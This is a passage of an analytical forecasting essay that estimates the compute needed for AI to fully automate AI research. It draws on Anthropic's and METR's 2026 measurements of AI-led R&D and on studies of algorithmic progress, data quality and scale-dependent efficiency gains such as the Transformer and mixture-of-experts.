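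The requirement also depends on the shape of the curve. Crox's aggressive variant reaches full automation after two years of twelvefold annual growth in effective compute, which implies a requirement of about 10²⁹ FLOP, lower than anything in the table. This is roughly the result of spreading the 4.5 OOMs evenly over the logarithm of the share, so that 10% is halfway from 1% to 100%. Davidson's curve is steeper at first and leaves more of the increase in compute for the end.

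The table spans less than five OOMs, compared with about 22 for Cotra's distribution, but the ranges aren't comparable because Crox chose a few illustrative scenarios and did not assign probabilities to them. Davidson's plausible range for the last part of the gap alone is seven OOMs wide. Adding uncertainty about the starting share and the model's effective compute would produce a much wider range than the table's.

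A wider gap also has opposite effects in the two calculations. Davidson often holds the requirement for full automation fixed, so a wider gap means that AI can do 20% of the work sooner and help develop its successors. Crox holds the current level of automation fixed, so a wider gap puts full automation further away.

### How much research AI was doing in 2026

Much better evidence about the starting share has since appeared, though most of it comes from one company. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much of AI research AI performs. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company compiled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July records and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of work,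 and a separate Claude evaluator rated the work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

Claude led about 26% of the measured work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously. Claude did the rating, so the figures could be biased in its favour. A person still has to supervise the tasks Claude leads, so they don't count as automated in Davidson's sense.

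The 26% figure can still serve as a new starting point. Suppose the models doing this work were trained with about 10²⁷ FLOP, twice as much as Grok 4, and algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year since 2022. Their effective compute would be about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. On Davidson's curve, going from 26% to 100% takes another 3.3 OOMs, so the requirement would be about 2 × 10³² FLOP, the same as Crox's estimate.

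The match is partly luck, since the training compute is an assumption. If supervised work counts for less and the true share is 10%, the requirement rises to 2 × 10³³ FLOP. Expressing the result as a distance from the models of mid-2026 is safer, because the distance doesn't depend on the reference year or the training compute. That distance is about 3.3 OOMs for a share of 26% and 4.5 OOMs for a share of 10%.

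### What faster progress implies

A second kind of evidence is the pace of research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal company data. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and conducted about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic had improved its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

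The public estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The score had been growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with considerable uncertainty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the attribution to AI.

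Working out the share of tasks AI has automated from the pace of progress first requires an estimate of how much AI helps researchers. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) starts from the assumption that training compute keeps growing at its old rate, in which case algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. Researchers also need compute for experiments, and if experiments and labour matter about equally, labour must increase by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or four to nine times. Each further improvement takes more work to find than the last, so Cotra suggests that labour had increased about tenfold by late 2026. Anthropic's staff informally estimated a twelvefold increase.

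In Davidson's model, automating a share x of research tasks multiplies the research done by between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³, depending on how much the remaining human tasks slow the rest. A tenfold increase therefore implies that AI has automated between 54% and 90% of tasks. On Davidson's curve, that leaves 0.3 to 1.5 OOMs, much less than the 3.3 implied by Anthropic's count.

The two estimates are hard to reconcile, because by the same formula automating 26% of tasks would multiply research labour by only 1.4 to 2.5. The gap may be partly because Claude also speeds up tasks it doesn't lead, whereas Davidson's model treats each task as either automated or not. The tenfold figure may also be too high. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would give them more compute for experiments. Allowing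 for this lowers AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to below 50%, which would mean that less has been automated so far and there is more left to automate.

Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. Cotra describes the threshold as a pace, observed or expected, that is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. The announcement is weaker evidence than its wording suggests, because the filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), bases the claim on the company's expectations for its future models and the general pace of its progress, not on observations of current models. On 9 November, the company had published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the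 threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

The announcement is therefore partly a forecast, and it concerns speed rather than the share of work automated. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) goes further and considers it plausible that the company's models of mid-July had already crossed its early warning threshold.

Earlier in 2026, METR had also tested how much agents could contribute without human help. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and estimated the budget at which people became more cost-effective than AI. Each 1% improvement in training time cost about $2,500 in human labour. METR spent more than $10,000 on runs with several models, and the break-even budgets ranged from zero to $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 produced no real improvement.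 GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did, but people could have matched their gains for a few thousand dollars.

These results imply that the requirement is above the effective compute of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, since models that fall behind people after $3,000 of work can't have automated AI research. They are weaker evidence about the upper limit, because a researcher working with an agent might achieve far more than either would alone, and stronger models have appeared since.

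Anthropic's count and the faster pace make a high upper limit harder to justify. Anyone who proposes a requirement many OOMs beyond the models of 2026 now has to explain why the remaining tasks are so much harder than the ones AI already does. The evidence doesn't rule out such a requirement, though. If going from 20% to 100% automation takes eight OOMs, the top of Davidson's range, AI could be leading a quarter of the work today and still be nearly seven OOMs short.

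### The starting share and the last tasks

The share of research automated is hard to define because research isn't a fixed list of tasks. Davidson acknowledges that new tasks keep appearing and that the share depends on how much one is willing to pay for AI to do them. People also do more of a task when it becomes easier. A company whose engineers write eight times as much code may be testing many more ideas without finding good ones any more often.

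A large increase in code can come with only a small increase in research. One commenter on Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift gives the example of researchers who spend half their time on work other than coding. If every piece of code needs the same amount of that other work, even instant coding can only double their output.

Surveying researchers doesn't settle the question either. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Earlier METR research had also shown that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

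Even if we knew exactly what share of tasks AI already automates, we wouldn't know how much compute the last tasks require. AI has presumably automated the easiest tasks first, and in Kwa's model the last percent can require several OOMs. One way to judge whether that is likely is to estimate how much an OOM improves AI. Ryan Greenblatt guesses in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* that ten times the effective compute would give three times as many copies of a model, each running 1.25 times as fast and about 1.2 standard deviations more able, measured by the spread of ability among people in the same profession.

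At that rate, Davidson's four OOMs would add nearly five standard deviations, about the distance from the middle of a profession of two million people to its best member. In Greenblatt's example, the median employee of an AI company is about three standard deviations, or 2.5 OOMs, below its few best researchers. A gap of four OOMs therefore seems sufficient, perhaps generous, for a model that starts out as good as an ordinary professional.

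Greenblatt attaches huge error bars to the 1.2, and the evidence justifies them. GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, and it scored half a standard deviation higher on one exam and almost two higher on another. Greenblatt also meant the rule mainly for AI that already matches top researchers. The rule's biggest weakness here is that it describes average ability, while the last tasks to be automated are those where AI is furthest below its own average. A model could write code better than anyone and still choose experiments badly, and it isn't clear how much another OOM would improve its choices.

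Davidson estimates that letting models use more computation on each problem could reduce the training run needed for full automation by one to three OOMs. He cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. But this works best where good answers are easy to recognise. The last tasks to be automated are probably the ones where extra attempts help least, such as choosing a research direction, which may take months to prove right or wrong.

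It is also unclear whether AI has progressed through the early tasks faster than Davidson expected, because the answer depends on how quickly algorithms have improved. Davidson's best guess was that AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks at 10³² effective FLOP in 2020 algorithms, and that research would need somewhat less. If a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 could do about a fifth of research, and algorithms had become three times as efficient each year since 2020, the model used about 7 × 10²⁹ effective FLOP, two OOMs less than Davidson's figure. If efficiency had instead grown tenfold a year, it used 10³³, one OOM more.

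## How fast better algorithms and data cut the compute needed

Whether algorithms become three or ten times as efficient each year affects both how far AI seems to have come and how far it could get by 2030. Forecasters call this rate algorithmic progress, though it includes gains from better data.

Training old and new designs side by side would be the most direct way to measure this progress, but it costs too much at the size of a frontier model. Most researchers instead estimate it from the release dates, training compute and test scores of existing models, in one of two ways.

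### Tracking the cheapest model at a fixed score

The simpler method is to choose a test score, then list the first model to reach it and every later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The slope of a line fitted to these models' compute over time gives the yearly rate at which the compute needed falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) applies this method to models released between 2023 and 2025, using Epoch AI's compute estimates and an index that averages ten benchmarks.

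In one of Scher's examples, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B used about a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, and outperformed it. A tenfold saving in that time is equivalent to about 40× a year. However, the newer model writes much longer answers, so it takes more compute to run, which offsets some of the saving in training.

Scher repeated the exercise at twelve scores and got rates from 2× to 30,000× a year. The median was 16×, and an average weighted by Scher's confidence in each line was 57×. After taking other research into account, Scher made an overall guess of 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

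Each line is drawn through only two to eight models, so one outlier can change its slope a lot. The 30,000× line starts with xAI's Grok 3, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score with far less compute. The gap arose because xAI had used a lot of compute, not because algorithms had improved tenfold in a week. When a critic objected that Grok 3 and another very large model were driving the results, Scher removed both. The weighted average fell to 44× but the median stayed at 16×, so the median is the better figure to use.

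### Fitting a statistical model

The other method fits one equation to all the models at once. The best-known example is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which starts from the Chinchilla scaling law. It multiplies the number of parameters and the amount of training text by efficiency factors that grow at a constant rate each year, then estimates the growth rates that best fit the results of 231 models from 2012 to 2023.

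Across the versions of the equation tested, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every seven and a half months, a 3× reduction per year. Epoch AI gives a 95% interval of 1.5× to 64×, based on updated data. The estimate covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the data end before reasoning models appeared.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a simpler equation:

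score = k × log(compute) + b

The score combines results from 38 benchmarks, k measures how much extra compute raises the score, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, each family trained with a single recipe. Ten times the compute added about 0.39 points. At the frontier, b rose by about 0.30 points a year. Gaining 0.30 points from compute alone would take 10^(0.30/0.39), or about six, times as much compute, so better algorithms and data cut the compute needed about sixfold a year.

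That figure depends heavily on k, which comes from four models in each family. Llama 2 alone gives 4× and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20×, and the confidence intervals for the three families together run from 1× to 50×. With the same benchmark results, estimating k from all models with known compute gives about 3×, while an ordinary regression on compute and date gives 20×.

A third version uses METR's time horizon instead of benchmark scores. The time horizon is how long a task takes a human when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate that ten times the training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times longer, a figure based on only two model families. The horizon has doubled every seven months, which would require roughly 14 times more compute each year if compute were the only cause. Training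 compute actually grew about fourfold a year, leaving a factor of about 3.5 a year for algorithms, with a 95% interval of 2 to 37. This estimate includes some gains from post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant.

### Newer estimates

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fitted a similar equation to 809 models and added a term for each major developer. They found that progress shared by the whole field cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.5 between two periods whose midpoints are about 1.6 years apart, or roughly 3.5× a year. Their sample excludes reasoning models, and the compute figures for some proprietary models are rough outside estimates.

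Their paper also shows how much the estimate depends on which models are included. Their published coefficients imply that the shared saving over the same period is only 2.2-fold among ten major developers, but about 50-fold among the half of those developers' models with the most compute. They also tracked the least compute any model needed to score 15% on a test of knowledge and reasoning. Between January 2023 and March 2025 at the latest, that amount fell 50-fold among major developers and about 8,000-fold when small developers were included, or at least 6× and 60× a year.

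Anson Ho, the lead author of two of the papers above, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026. Ho's best guess was that better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for all training, including post-training, by 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Ho cautioned that these estimates might change from day to day.

| Source | What it covers | Rate per year | Interval | Gain over four years at that rate |
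|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%) | 80 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Time horizon, some post-training | 3.5× | 2× to 37× (95%) | 150 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers | About 3.5× | Not given as a yearly rate | 150 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Frontier models, without distilled ones | 6× | 1× to 50× across families | 1,300 |
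| Epoch AI | All training, personal judgement | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) | 10,000 |
| Scher | Catching up with existing models | 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) | 160,000 |

Summaries for policymakers also vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2× to 6×, citing a single study from 2024, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on AI governance, gives 3× to 60×. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) found that estimates still differed by an order of magnitude in October 2026. In its simulations of whether AI research could become self-accelerating, knowing this rate would resolve 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs combined.

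### Catching up and pushing ahead

The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Scher's figures describe how quickly other developers can match an existing model with less compute. Scher distinguishes this from how much more capability a frontier developer can get from a given amount of compute, which is the measure a forecast for 2030 requires.

Catching up is easier partly because of distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example cited by Epoch AI, kept 97% of the capabilities of Google's BERT with 3% of the training compute. That is a gain of more than thirtyfold counting only DistilBERT's training, but BERT had to be trained first, and the two runs together took more compute than BERT alone.

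Catch-up rates are probably too high to use for A, the algorithmic gain in the forecasting formula, because the first AI able to automate research will have no equally capable model to learn from. Developers may sometimes distil a frontier model from a larger one of their own, but then the larger model's compute should be counted in the total.

Distillation can't explain all of the measured progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main estimate, which was a rate of 6×. Including them lowered the rate to 5×. This test is imperfect because companies often don't disclose which models they have distilled.

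### How much comes from better data

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved 10× a year, the newer model should be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs have a lot in common. Ho doubts that changes in architecture account for a gain that large, and thinks better data explains most of it. Some of the gain may also come from improvements that help more in larger training runs.

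Developers used to train on largely unfiltered web pages. They now filter the text heavily, choose the mix of sources, and add text written by other models to teach specific skills. Epoch AI estimates that data-related costs at OpenAI and Anthropic are in the billions of dollars. Ho isn't sure that better data explains the measured gains, since some studies try to exclude synthetic data and still find very fast progress.

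Better data still lowers the compute requirement, so it belongs in a forecast, but it may lower the requirement less for research than for benchmarks. Training on data that closely resembles exam questions will raise exam scores with little compute, but won't necessarily teach a model to choose good experiments. Ho, Denain and colleagues tested for this kind of effect by comparing benchmarks on which leading companies report results with benchmarks on which they don't. Models scored 0.12 points higher on the first group, equivalent to about a fifth of a year's progress at the frontier, and the difference was not statistically significant. This suggests that overfitting to particular tests is limited, but it is weaker evidence about research, much of which lacks the clear right answers that nearly all benchmarks have.

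The measured rate also depends on how difficult the test is. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, an earlier study of image recognition, found that rates from the fixed-score method could differ by about a factor of ten depending on whether the chosen score was easy or hard to reach.

### What post-training adds

None of the estimates fully captures post-training, because developers publish little about how much compute they spend on it. Progress looks too slow if an estimate leaves out post-training improvements, as the 2024 estimate of 3× does, and too fast if it counts them but not the compute spent on them. Scher uses mostly pre-training compute and estimates that the missing share was under 10% for the vast majority of the models, though not for Grok 4.

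Epoch AI estimates that the gains from early reasoning models on some science and maths benchmarks were equivalent to roughly a tenfold increase in training compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate a similar gain of 9.6-fold, with a 90% interval of about 4 to 35, for the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. But part of the reasoning models' advantage comes from computing for longer on each question, which shifts compute from training to use.

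The price of running models provides a separate check. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites a study by Gundlach and colleagues of how fast the price of a given level of performance has fallen among open models. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, the study found a decline of about 3× a year. The paper also quotes a guess of about 4× from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The price study measures the efficiency of running models, which can improve at a different rate from the efficiency of training them.

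### Whitfill's objection

The 2024 equation wrongly assumes that every developer has equally good algorithms and data in any given year. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers matched others' performance with up to 61 times less compute, and that efficiency varied about 40-fold between models from the same company.

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) explains that the estimated rate of progress could be wrong because developers decide how much data to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. The equation finds the rate by dividing the yearly improvement in performance by a measure of how much extra data helps. If developers with better algorithms use less data, extra data looks less useful than it is, so the divisor is too small and the estimated rate is too fast. If they use more data, the estimated rate is too slow.

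Controlled experiments put the divisor at about 0.37, while Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated about 0.04. As a first pass, Whitfill concludes that their estimated rate could be nine times too fast. The factor of nine applies on a logarithmic scale, so a rate of 3× a year (0.48 orders of magnitude) would fall to about 1.13× a year (0.05 orders of magnitude).

Whitfill stresses that the two divisors could differ for many other reasons, and the 2024 paper attributes the gap to the sizes of the models in its data. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year could appear as 16.5% or as 93%, depending on how developers' use of data related to the quality of their algorithms. The objection therefore makes the 2024 estimate much less certain in both directions.

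A rate of 1.13× fits poorly with direct comparisons. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 and does far better on a broad exam-style benchmark. Epoch AI calculates that this implies progress of 2× to 5× a year. At 1.13× a year, five years of progress would equal less than a doubling of compute. The Llama-based estimate also avoids part of the problem, because it measures the effect of compute among models with the same recipe. Even allowing for the objection, the evidence supports progress of a few times a year or more, but not a figure as precise as 3×.

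### Four years of compounding

Differences in the yearly rate of algorithmic improvement compound over four years. The 80% interval in Epoch AI's newsletter runs from 2× a year, which gives a 16-fold improvement (1.2 OOMs), to 50× a year, which gives about a 6 million-fold improvement (6.8 OOMs). The gap of 5.6 OOMs is twice the growth in physical compute over the same period at the current pace. If the probability is spread evenly over a ten-OOM range of possible compute requirements, that gap alone could change the probability of reaching the requirement by 56 percentage points.

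This calculation assumes that the rate, whatever it is, stays constant. If the interval described random variation from year to year, good and bad years would partly cancel, and the four-year range would be about half as wide on a log scale. The wider range is closer to the truth, because most of the uncertainty comes from poor measurement of a rate that presumably doesn't vary that much from year to year. But a rate that is possible for one year might not last for four.

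### Whether 50× a year could last

Fifty-fold progress each year is 1.7 OOMs a year. If the Transformer and reasoning models were each worth about one OOM, four years at that pace would take the equivalent of nearly seven such advances. If the gains applied equally to training runs of every size, a developer could then match Grok 4 with about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, some 7,000 times less than Chinchilla used. The 2024 dataset contains no saving of even 10,000-fold. Mertens and colleagues found an 8,000-fold drop in the compute needed to reach a low score, but the first model to reach that score may have done so very inefficiently.

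Developers can also make some improvements only once. Tadepalli's examples are removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and data. The shift to reasoning models also made recent progress look unusually fast. A rate measured across that shift will overestimate later progress unless something equally valuable comes along every year or so.

The best argument for very fast progress is that AI now helps with the research. If Anthropic's algorithms now improve two to three times as fast as before, as Cotra's reasoning implies, an earlier rate of 3× a year becomes 9× to 27× a year. An earlier rate of 10× becomes 100× to 1,000×, well above the top of Ho's February 2026 interval. That interval may therefore already be too low for the leading company, though this assumes that the benchmarks reflect general ability.

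Keeping up such a pace is harder than reaching it, because improvements get harder to find. A 50× pace for four years looks unlikely unless AI takes over most of the research early in the period. Ho gives a 15% chance that algorithms would improve by five orders of magnitude within a year once AI had automated research, but that jump would come too late to help automate it.

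## Algorithmic gains that grow with the size of the training run

Researchers who estimate algorithmic progress nearly always assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Ho, Denain and colleagues suspected that the compute needed might fall faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹, but they had too little data to check, so they assumed the same rate at both scales. If savings do grow with the size of the run, some of the measured algorithmic progress comes from spending more on compute, and that part would stop if training runs stopped growing.

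A scale-independent gain is the same for every run, so a method that halves the compute needed at 10¹⁵ FLOP also halves it at 10²⁵ FLOP. A scale-dependent gain grows with the size of the run. The best-documented example is the Transformer, which seems to match its predecessor with about 6 times less compute at 10¹⁵ FLOP and, by extrapolation, several hundred times less at 10²² FLOP.

### How a steeper curve produces a growing gain

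For a given training method, a model's loss usually falls as a power of training compute:

L − E = K × C^(−α)

E is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, as in the Chinchilla law. K is a constant, and α is the steepness of the line when L − E is plotted against C with both on logarithmic scales.

Suppose the old method has constants K₀ and α₀ and the new one has K₁ and α₁. The two reach the same loss when K₀ × C₀^(−α₀) = K₁ × C₁^(−α₁). Solving for C₀ and dividing by C₁ gives the new method's compute-equivalent gain:

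G = C₀/C₁ = (K₀/K₁)^(1/α₀) × C₁^(α₁/α₀ − 1)

If the two methods have the same α, the last factor equals one and the gain is constant. If the new method's α is larger, the gain grows as a power of the compute used. Effective compute, in the old method's units, is C₁ × G, which grows as C₁^(α₁/α₀), faster than physical compute.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured these exponents for the Transformer and for the LSTM, the design it replaced, which reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. They found an α of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for a modern Transformer, a ratio of about 1.39. Each tenfold increase in a Transformer's physical compute therefore multiplies its effective compute, measured as the compute an LSTM would need to match it, by about 24. As a result, a developer who trained larger Transformers every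 year would appear to have better algorithms each time, even without discovering any.

### Looking for the missing 22,000×

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that language-model algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the inventions responsible. They took a modern Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an alternative, and compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

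Most of the changes had little effect. A newer activation function, the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input, gave a gain of 1.17×. A newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44×, and the choice among common learning-rate schedules made a difference of less than 1.05×. The biggest gains came from moving the step that keeps numbers inside the network in a stable range (1.87×) and from using the AdamW optimiser instead of plain gradient descent (1.67×).

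The gains also overlapped, so swapping components one at a time exaggerates how much each contributed. The results of reverting four components separately implied that the modern Transformer should be 3.55 times as efficient as an approximation of the 2017 version. When the team reverted all four together, the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient. The paper compares swapping a single part to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might do worse than it did in a Model T.

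The modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach that loss. Including other studies' estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and the mixture-of-experts design raises the total to about 76×. That leaves a factor of almost 300 unexplained.

The team then trained each design at a range of sizes on the same web text. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM about 20 million. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the runs used between 10¹³ and 10¹⁸ FLOP, with the LSTMs below 10¹⁷. In the original results, the Transformer's gain was 6.3× at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26× at 3 × 10¹⁶. A revised version of the paper gives 7.9× and 29× at two loss levels that correspond to roughly the same compute.

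The 2017-style Transformer had an α of 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093, and changing the optimiser had little effect on α. The team therefore treats the later improvements as scale-independent. This reading is reasonable, though even a difference of 0.004 in α would nearly double the value of those improvements as training compute increases from 10¹⁶ to 10²² FLOP.

The other scale-dependent gain came from correcting a mistaken rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models, with parameters growing as the 0.73 power of compute and training text as the 0.27 power. The Chinchilla law of 2022 implied that both should grow at about the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the Chinchilla law was true and calculated how much compute the older rule would waste.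 By their formula, the gain from the correction is about 1.2× at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²² and nearly 50× at 10²⁵. These gains were calculated rather than measured in experiments, and for many models, outsiders don't know which rule the developer followed.

The table shows the revised paper's totals at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, its figure for a notable model in 2023.

| Change | Gain in 2023 | Treated as scale-dependent? | Evidence |
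|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a Transformer sized by Kaplan's rule | 352× | Yes | Small experiments, extrapolated |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | Yes | Calculated from the Chinchilla law |
| Mixture-of-experts | 2× | No | Other studies |
| Other Transformer improvements since 2017 | 1.3× | No | Small experiments |
| All of these | 3,360× | 88% on a logarithmic scale | |

In an abstract presented at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, Gundlach and colleagues reported a total gain of 6,930×, with close to 90% coming from scale-dependent changes. The revision is newer, since it cites an article from September 2026. It halves the total, but this only lowers the yearly rate over the eleven years from 2.2× to 2.1×. The 22,000× gain the team set out to explain is still 6.5 times the revised total.

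### Progress along two compute paths

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) reports that the paper's original projections imply a gain of 21,400× if training compute follows its historical path, but only 155× if it stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

Forethought assigns both gains to the years 2017 to 2025, which gives doubling times of about 7 months along the historical path and 13 months at fixed compute. Both are too short, because Gundlach and colleagues use a baseline LSTM of a type available in 2012 and count from that year when they give yearly rates. Epoch AI explains that the compute trend they use reaches about 10²³ FLOP in 2024 or 2025, and the original gain passes 20,000× at that scale. Over the thirteen years from 2012 to 2025, the doubling times are about 11 and 21 months.

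The revised exponents reduce the larger figure to under 10,000× and leave the smaller one close to 155×. In both versions, progress at fixed compute is a little over half as fast on a logarithmic scale. Nearly all of it comes from the Transformer. At 10¹⁸ FLOP, everything else on the list gives less than a threefold gain over thirteen years.

### The rate depends on the baseline

Suppose a developer trains a series of modern Transformers, using more compute each year and changing nothing else. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the series' algorithmic efficiency improves by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs. If the models all use mixture-of-experts and the baseline is an ordinary Transformer, the efficiency gain stays at 2×, so the measured progress from year to year is zero. Both measurements are correct relative to their baselines.

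The rate also depends on the size of the run. The paper suggests that over the same period, algorithms may have become only about 20 times as efficient for runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, a smaller improvement than in hardware. For runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the size of the largest runs of early 2023, its revised fits imply a gain of around 30,000×.

A forecast should measure algorithmic progress from the requirement's reference year, usually 2020 or later, when language models were already Transformers. Those requirements already include the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, however large it gets, so counting its growth as later progress would count it twice. The same applies to the gain from correcting Kaplan's mistake, because the hypothetical experts in Davidson's definition have years to experiment before they design the final run.

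Rates estimated from models released between 2012 and 2023 are the most prone to this error, since many of the early models were LSTMs. Estimates from models released since 2023 avoid it, but they can still include gains that came from larger runs rather than new ideas. The forecast depends on the gain over the reference year's best methods at the scale of the largest runs in 2030, which nobody has measured.

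### How far the small experiments can be trusted

Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, considers the evidence for scale dependence substantial but not conclusive. The obvious weakness is that the totals extrapolate from small experiments by about five orders of magnitude. Scale dependence could change with scale, and over that range a small error in α produces a large error in the estimated gain.

The revised paper tests this by changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction while keeping the measured result at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total then ranges from 485× to 35,860×. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the progress in both cases, so the conclusion about the source of the gains is much more robust than the 3,360× estimate.

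The extrapolation may also be too steep. The paper cites an estimate by Sanderson and colleagues that the Transformer gave a 20× to 50× gain at around 10¹⁹ FLOP, whereas the fitted curves give more than 100×. The LSTMs may not have had the best settings. The team found very little research on how to scale them, and the field took years to find good settings for large Transformers. Better LSTM settings at each size could narrow the difference in slope.

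### Mixture-of-experts

Another objection is that the paper treats mixture-of-experts as a constant 2× gain and so understates how much algorithmic gains depend on scale. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token, so it can have far more parameters without doing more arithmetic per token.

For *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models at Ant Group to measure the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over ordinary, or dense, models. This advantage grew as a power of compute in every mixture-of-experts design they tested. From experiments between 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, they predicted an advantage of more than 7× at 10²² FLOP for a model that uses about 3% of its experts at a time.

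To test the prediction, they trained two models on the same trillion tokens: a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion are active for each token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss with less than a seventh of the compute. This is better evidence than the LSTM comparison because the team checked its extrapolation with a training run well beyond the range of the original experiments.

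Forethought also cites an older study in which the gain was 20× at only 10²⁰ FLOP, so its exact size is uncertain. The gain also grows much more slowly with compute than the Transformer's lead over the LSTM. Ten times the compute increases the gain by about a quarter, according to Tian and colleagues' formula, but more than doubles the Transformer's lead.

If mixture-of-experts gave a 7× gain at 2023 scale, the paper's total would rise to nearly 12,000×, and about 97% of it, measured logarithmically, would depend on scale. That would close much of the gap with the 22,000× estimate. But the 7× gain relies on designs with many small experts, and Gundlach and colleagues place newer ways of scaling the number of experts outside the period they studied, so the gain is more relevant to progress after 2023 than before it.

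### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. They thought better data could plausibly give a gain of up to 3×, but considered this too uncertain to include in the 3,360×. Patel and Han (2026) have since found a larger effect in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained small models using different combinations of model designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses on different collections aren't comparable.

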